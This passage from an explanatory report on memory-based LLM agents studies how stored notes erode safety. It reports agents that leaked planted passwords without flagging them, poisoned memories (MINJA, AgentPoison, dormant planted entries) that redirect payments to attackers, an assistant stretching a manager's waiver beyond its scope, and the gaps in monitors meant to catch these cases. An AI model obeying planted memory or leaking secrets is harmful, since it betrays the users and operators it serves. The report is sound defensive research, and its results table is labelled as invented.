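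The experiment on file-based agents tested OpenClaw and SecLaw, which run on a user's own computer and keep their memory in plain text files. The researchers planted unique passwords and searched the agents' replies, files and logs for them, so they needed no judge. In each of the 20 probes, the agent had earlier stored a workflow note that could lead it to expose a password. The researchers varied only the amount of unrelated, routine material around the note, from none to 20,000 tokens.

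Violations rose in all seven combinations of model and platform, most for Claude Haiku 4.5 and least for Opus 4.6. No agent pointed out the problem. With only 20 probes, the individual figures are rough. GPT-5.4's violation rate levelled off at 10% (two failures) on OpenClaw and reached 30% (six failures) on SecLaw. The 95% intervals run from about 1% to 32% and from 12% to 54%, so the difference between the platforms could be chance.

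This result is closely relevant to the erosion argument because the harmful note was present throughout and only ordinary work was added. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues likewise report in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from harmless tasks alone can make an agent less safe in risky situations. Their explanation is that such experience mostly records how to carry out tasks and seldom when to refuse. A refund assistant's memory would be skewed in the same way.

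### Reading the memories before the agent answers

A violation counts as memory-induced only if its content came from a retrieved item, so some sign of the risk should be present before the agent writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks for such signs.

The monitor extracts the people and attributes mentioned in the request and in each retrieved memory, then checks how they overlap. If a request comes from one diabetic patient and a memory is about another, they share an attribute but not a person, which is a warning sign. The monitor combines this overlap with details such as each memory's age and similarity score to predict whether the reply will be a violation. If so, the system can remove the suspect items, answer without memory or send the case for review.

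On requests kept out of its training, the monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical history and 98.4% in the registrar's. These figures are its recall, $R$. Precision, $P$, is the share of alarms that are correct, and the researchers combine the two in a score called $F_1$, the harmonic mean that *OffTopicEval* also uses. Solving for precision gives

$$P = \frac{F_1 R}{2R - F_1}.$$

The reported $F_1$ scores of 0.692 and 0.573 imply a precision of about 54% for the medical history and 40% for the registrar's, so roughly half of the alarms were false. These precision figures are approximate because the reported scores are averages over eight memory designs.

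The paper doesn't report how common violations were in this test, so the share of safe requests that set off an alarm can only be estimated. If violations made up 20% of the examples, the monitor flagged about 21% of safe requests in the medical history and 36% in the registrar's. If 10 of the shop's 1,000 monthly requests would go wrong, a monitor with those error rates would catch nearly all ten, but it would also raise between 200 and 360 false alarms. Sending each of these to staff would remove much of the benefit of automation. Answering the flagged requests without memory would be cheaper, and for a simple refund it might do no harm.

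The monitor's real precision is probably even lower, because it was trained on the judge's labels, some of which are wrong. If we combine the monitor's precision with the judge's, about one alarm in three would be a real violation in the medical history, and about one in nine in the registrar's history.

The monitor would also miss problems with the €50 rule. The researchers tested it on records about patients and students, where a mismatch between people reveals the problem. A note that waives approvals contains no such mismatch, and in *The Memory Trap* even narrowly worded notes led to unsafe actions.

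### Testing which memory is responsible

*DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces harmful outcomes to the memories that cause them. In its example, an agent that books flights retrieves five memories, including one that looks suspicious but is harmless and one that looks routine but supplies an attacker's payment address. A filter that relies on the text might remove the harmless one. The reliable way to identify the harmful memory is to change one memory, run the task again and see whether the outcome changes.

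Doing this for every memory on every request would be far too slow, so DriftGuard does it in advance, on training tasks. At each step, a language model rewrites one memory to remove any harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The agent then finishes the task three times with the original memory and three times with the rewritten one. The researchers record whether the rewriting changed the agent's next action, stopped an attack, prevented a policy violation or rescued a failed task. A model with seven billion weights learns to predict these four results from what is known before the agent acts. In use, it scores each retrieved memory, and the system rewrites those that score above a threshold.

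The researchers set the threshold so that the detector flagged 10% of harmless memories, then measured how many harmful memories it caught. These figures are for agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| Set of attacks | DriftGuard | Claude Opus 5, shown examples |
|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 67% | 53% |
| AgentPoison | 73% | 56% |
| MPBench | 55% | 40% |

In MPBench, about 4% of retrieved memories were harmful. Out of 1,000 memories, the detector would flag about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. A false alarm may do little harm, because DriftGuard rewrites flagged memories instead of deleting them. In one test with planted memories that stay dormant until a certain subject comes up, the defence cut the attack success rate from 77.4% to 3.3%. It also raised the agent's success rate at its proper tasks from 11.5% to 56.1%, and added about a second and a half per task. However, task success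 collapsed when the researchers lowered the threshold so far that the system rewrote nearly every memory.

Attackers planted all these memories, whereas the shop's problem involves no attacker. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) points out that a memory can become contaminated without an adversary, and that a defence designed against adversaries puts no limit on such contamination. A planted instruction to send money to a stranger is easier to recognise as wrong than a manager's genuine waiver from March. DriftGuard also changes one memory at a time, so it can miss harm that arises only when two memories appear together.

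The slow method that produces the detector's training data may be more useful to the shop than the detector itself. After an unauthorised refund, an engineer could restore the assistant's memory to its state at the time, then correct the notes one by one, rerunning the case after each correction until the assistant asks for approval. Cerruti and colleagues used much the same procedure.

### An untested design for governing memory

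Both the monitor and DriftGuard leave the memory unchanged and check what comes out. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose also controlling what goes into the memory. Their design, SSGM, is conceptual. They report no experiments, but offer three hypotheses for other researchers to test.

SSGM puts software between the agent and its memory. Before the agent stores a note, the software checks it against a protected set of core facts and rejects it if it contradicts them. When the agent retrieves notes, the software removes any that the current user isn't allowed to see and any that are out of date. It also keeps a permanent log of the original events and periodically uses that log to correct the working memory.

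In the shop, the statement "large refunds need no approval" would never reach the memory because it contradicts a core fact. "The manager waived approvals during the kettle recall" would be stored, since it is true and contradicts nothing, but the assistant could still apply that waiver to a blender refund.

The rule for stale notes has a similar gap. It gives each note a weight

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\left(\frac{\Delta\tau}{\eta}\right)^{\kappa}\right),$$

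where $\Delta\tau$ is the time since the agent last retrieved the note successfully, and $\eta$ and $\kappa$ set how quickly the weight falls. With $\eta = 30$ days and $\kappa = 1$, a note left alone for 60 days has a weight of 0.14. But a waiver that the assistant retrieves every day never ages, so the rule would spare the notes with the most influence. A fixed expiry date doesn't have this problem.

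Lam and colleagues also offer a theorem. If each update to the memory adds an error of at most $\epsilon$, the total after $T$ updates can reach $T\epsilon$. If the software restores the memory from the log every $N$ updates, the error stays near $N\epsilon$ however long the agent runs. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, 1,000 updates could add up to an error of 1.0, while restoring the memory every 50 updates would keep it near 0.05.

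The proof is sound, but it assumes the difficult part, that each correction restores the memory. It also measures error by how similar two texts are in meaning, and that similarity may hardly change when a note loses the words "this afternoon only". The rebuilding tests by Cerruti and colleagues, described earlier, showed how quickly errors can return. A single bad update can cause most of the damage, and an average error per step hides that.

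### A worked test of regained ability

The measures described so far detect unsafe behaviour. A refund assistant that had learned to write excellent poems would have a memory-induced violation rate of zero, because poems are harmless. A system can also have a low rate because it is incompetent. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) measured how often agents gave a particular tempting wrong answer, and some systems scored misleadingly well because they rarely gave any plausible answer.

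The trigger-probe protocol can measure ability if the probes are tasks outside the assistant's job and the score is the number of them it solves. The shop could run this version on its distilled assistant after six months and 6,000 conversations.

1. An engineer draws 50 tasks at random from each of eight subjects, for a total of 400. A program can check every answer. Nobody selects tasks because the assistant failed or passed them earlier.
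2. The engineer copies the memory as it stood after 0, 1,500, 3,000 and 6,000 conversations and freezes each copy.
3. The assistant attempts every task with each copy. Each request says that staff have authorised the task, so that a refusal out of obedience doesn't look like a lack of ability.
4. The unrestricted general model attempts the same tasks with an empty memory, which shows how much ability there was to lose. It also attempts them with the final memory, which shows how far the notes would help any model.
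5. The assistant attempts them once more with an equally long memory from an unrelated business. This control separates what the notes say from the mere presence of more text. *DRIFTLENS* (2026) uses noise controls in a similar way, to show that remembered details about a user shift a model's reasoning more than irrelevant changes do.
6. The engineer runs everything three times and counts a task as solved if at least two attempts succeed, since a model sometimes produces a right answer by luck.
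7. The assistant also handles 100 ordinary refund cases with each copy. If it fails those too, a low score on the other tasks may only mean that it has stopped working.

The invented results below compare the empty memory with the final one.

| Subject | Solved with empty memory | Solved with final memory | Solved by general model, empty memory | Share of lost ability regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
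| Medicines (50 tasks) | 5 | 19 | 42 | 38% |
| Consumer law (50) | 12 | 19 | 41 | 24% |
| Spreadsheet formulas (50) | 14 | 17 | 43 | 10% |
| Five other subjects (250) | 49 | 49 | 194 | 0% |
| All 400 tasks | 80 | 104 | 320 | 10% |

The last column is the ratio $\rho(t)$ from the direct test of erosion. Across all subjects, it is $(104-80)/(320-80) = 0.10$. That average would mislead the shop, because nearly all of the gain comes from two subjects that appear in its records.

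Is a rise of 24 tasks more than chance? The two runs use the same tasks, so only the tasks whose result changed carry information. Suppose the assistant gained 36 tasks and lost 12. If $b$ is the number gained, $c$ the number lost and $n$ the number of tasks, the standard error of the change is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{48 - 1.44}}{400} \approx 1.7\%.$$

The change is 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 2.7 to 9.3, so it is probably real. With 40 tasks and the same proportions, the interval would run from about −5 to 17, and the test would be inconclusive. Forty probes were enough for Al-Tawaha and colleagues because the effects they measured were much larger.

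To choose the number of tasks in advance, let $d$ be the smallest change worth detecting and $p$ the share of tasks whose result differs between the two runs in either direction. For an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% level, the test needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,p}{d^2}.$$

| Smallest change worth detecting | Tasks needed if 12% of results differ |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 95 |
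| 6 points | about 260 |
| 3 points | about 1,050 |

The tasks are not quite independent, because one leaflet may help with a dozen questions about medicines. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than these numbers imply, and a claim about general ability needs more subjects, not just more questions in each. The formula also doesn't account for the test using only one history, and six months at one shop might happen to include an unusually talkative pharmacist. Repeating the test with memories from several shops, or from different halves of the same records, would show how much the result depends on such chance details.

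The shop should also name its main comparison before it starts. If it checks three memories and eight subjects and reports whichever rose most, it will sometimes report a rise that is due to chance.

Further runs can explain any gain. The engineer would repeat the 14 additional medical tasks without the stored leaflets, as described earlier, to see whether the answers came from them. To measure permission, the engineer would run all 400 tasks again without the authorisation and count how many the assistant takes on uninvited. This count is the more useful measure for the version restricted only by instructions.

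The test detects only abilities that the current notes bring out. A relearning attack is better suited to finding abilities still hidden in the weights.

Once the tasks exist, repeating the test each month takes only 1,200 replies for each memory, with 400 tasks run three times each. If the provider of the underlying model releases a new version in the meantime, the engineer would have to rerun the old frozen copies on the new model. Otherwise, the shop could mistake the effects of the upgrade for erosion.

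### What the law requires when a purpose changes

Most duties under the European Union's AI Act depend on a system's intended purpose. According to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026), a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component of certain regulated products or for a listed use, such as hiring or credit scoring. A refund assistant would normally fall into neither category. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, postponing the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

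CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre on regulation, explains how the Act treats systems that change. A high-risk system goes through an assessment before it reaches the market. If a later change affects compliance or the intended purpose and the assessment did not anticipate it, the change is likely to count as a substantial modification and bring new duties. Under Article 25, a company that gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose legally becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. This would apply to a company that built a tool for ranking job applicants on top of a general chatbot.

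Gradual changes are harder to classify. In one of CERRE's cases, a company gives all its staff a general assistant, and HR begins using it to compare candidates. It is unclear whether that changes the intended purpose. CERRE also considers an agent that drifts into a high-risk activity by itself, and concludes that Article 25 fits this case poorly because nobody decided to deploy the agent for that activity. Excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them, according to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*.

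Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in 2022, lets medical device manufacturers seek advance approval for changes by submitting a "predetermined change control plan" to the Food and Drug Administration. They can then make the changes in the approved plan without a new application, but a major change to the intended use outside the plan generally requires one. Utah's pilot similarly sets conditions for each reduction in physician review. This approach suits scheduled updates, but a memory that grows every day changes the system without one.

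A plan for changing one system can also miss the effects on others. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system rates the risk of surgery and two others use its ratings, one to advise on anaesthetics and one to decide when to raise an alarm after an operation. The first system's maker recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes its ratings more accurate for elderly patients. However, the other two systems now receive ratings unlike those used to validate them, so the alarms may become less reliable even though the alarm system itself hasn't changed.
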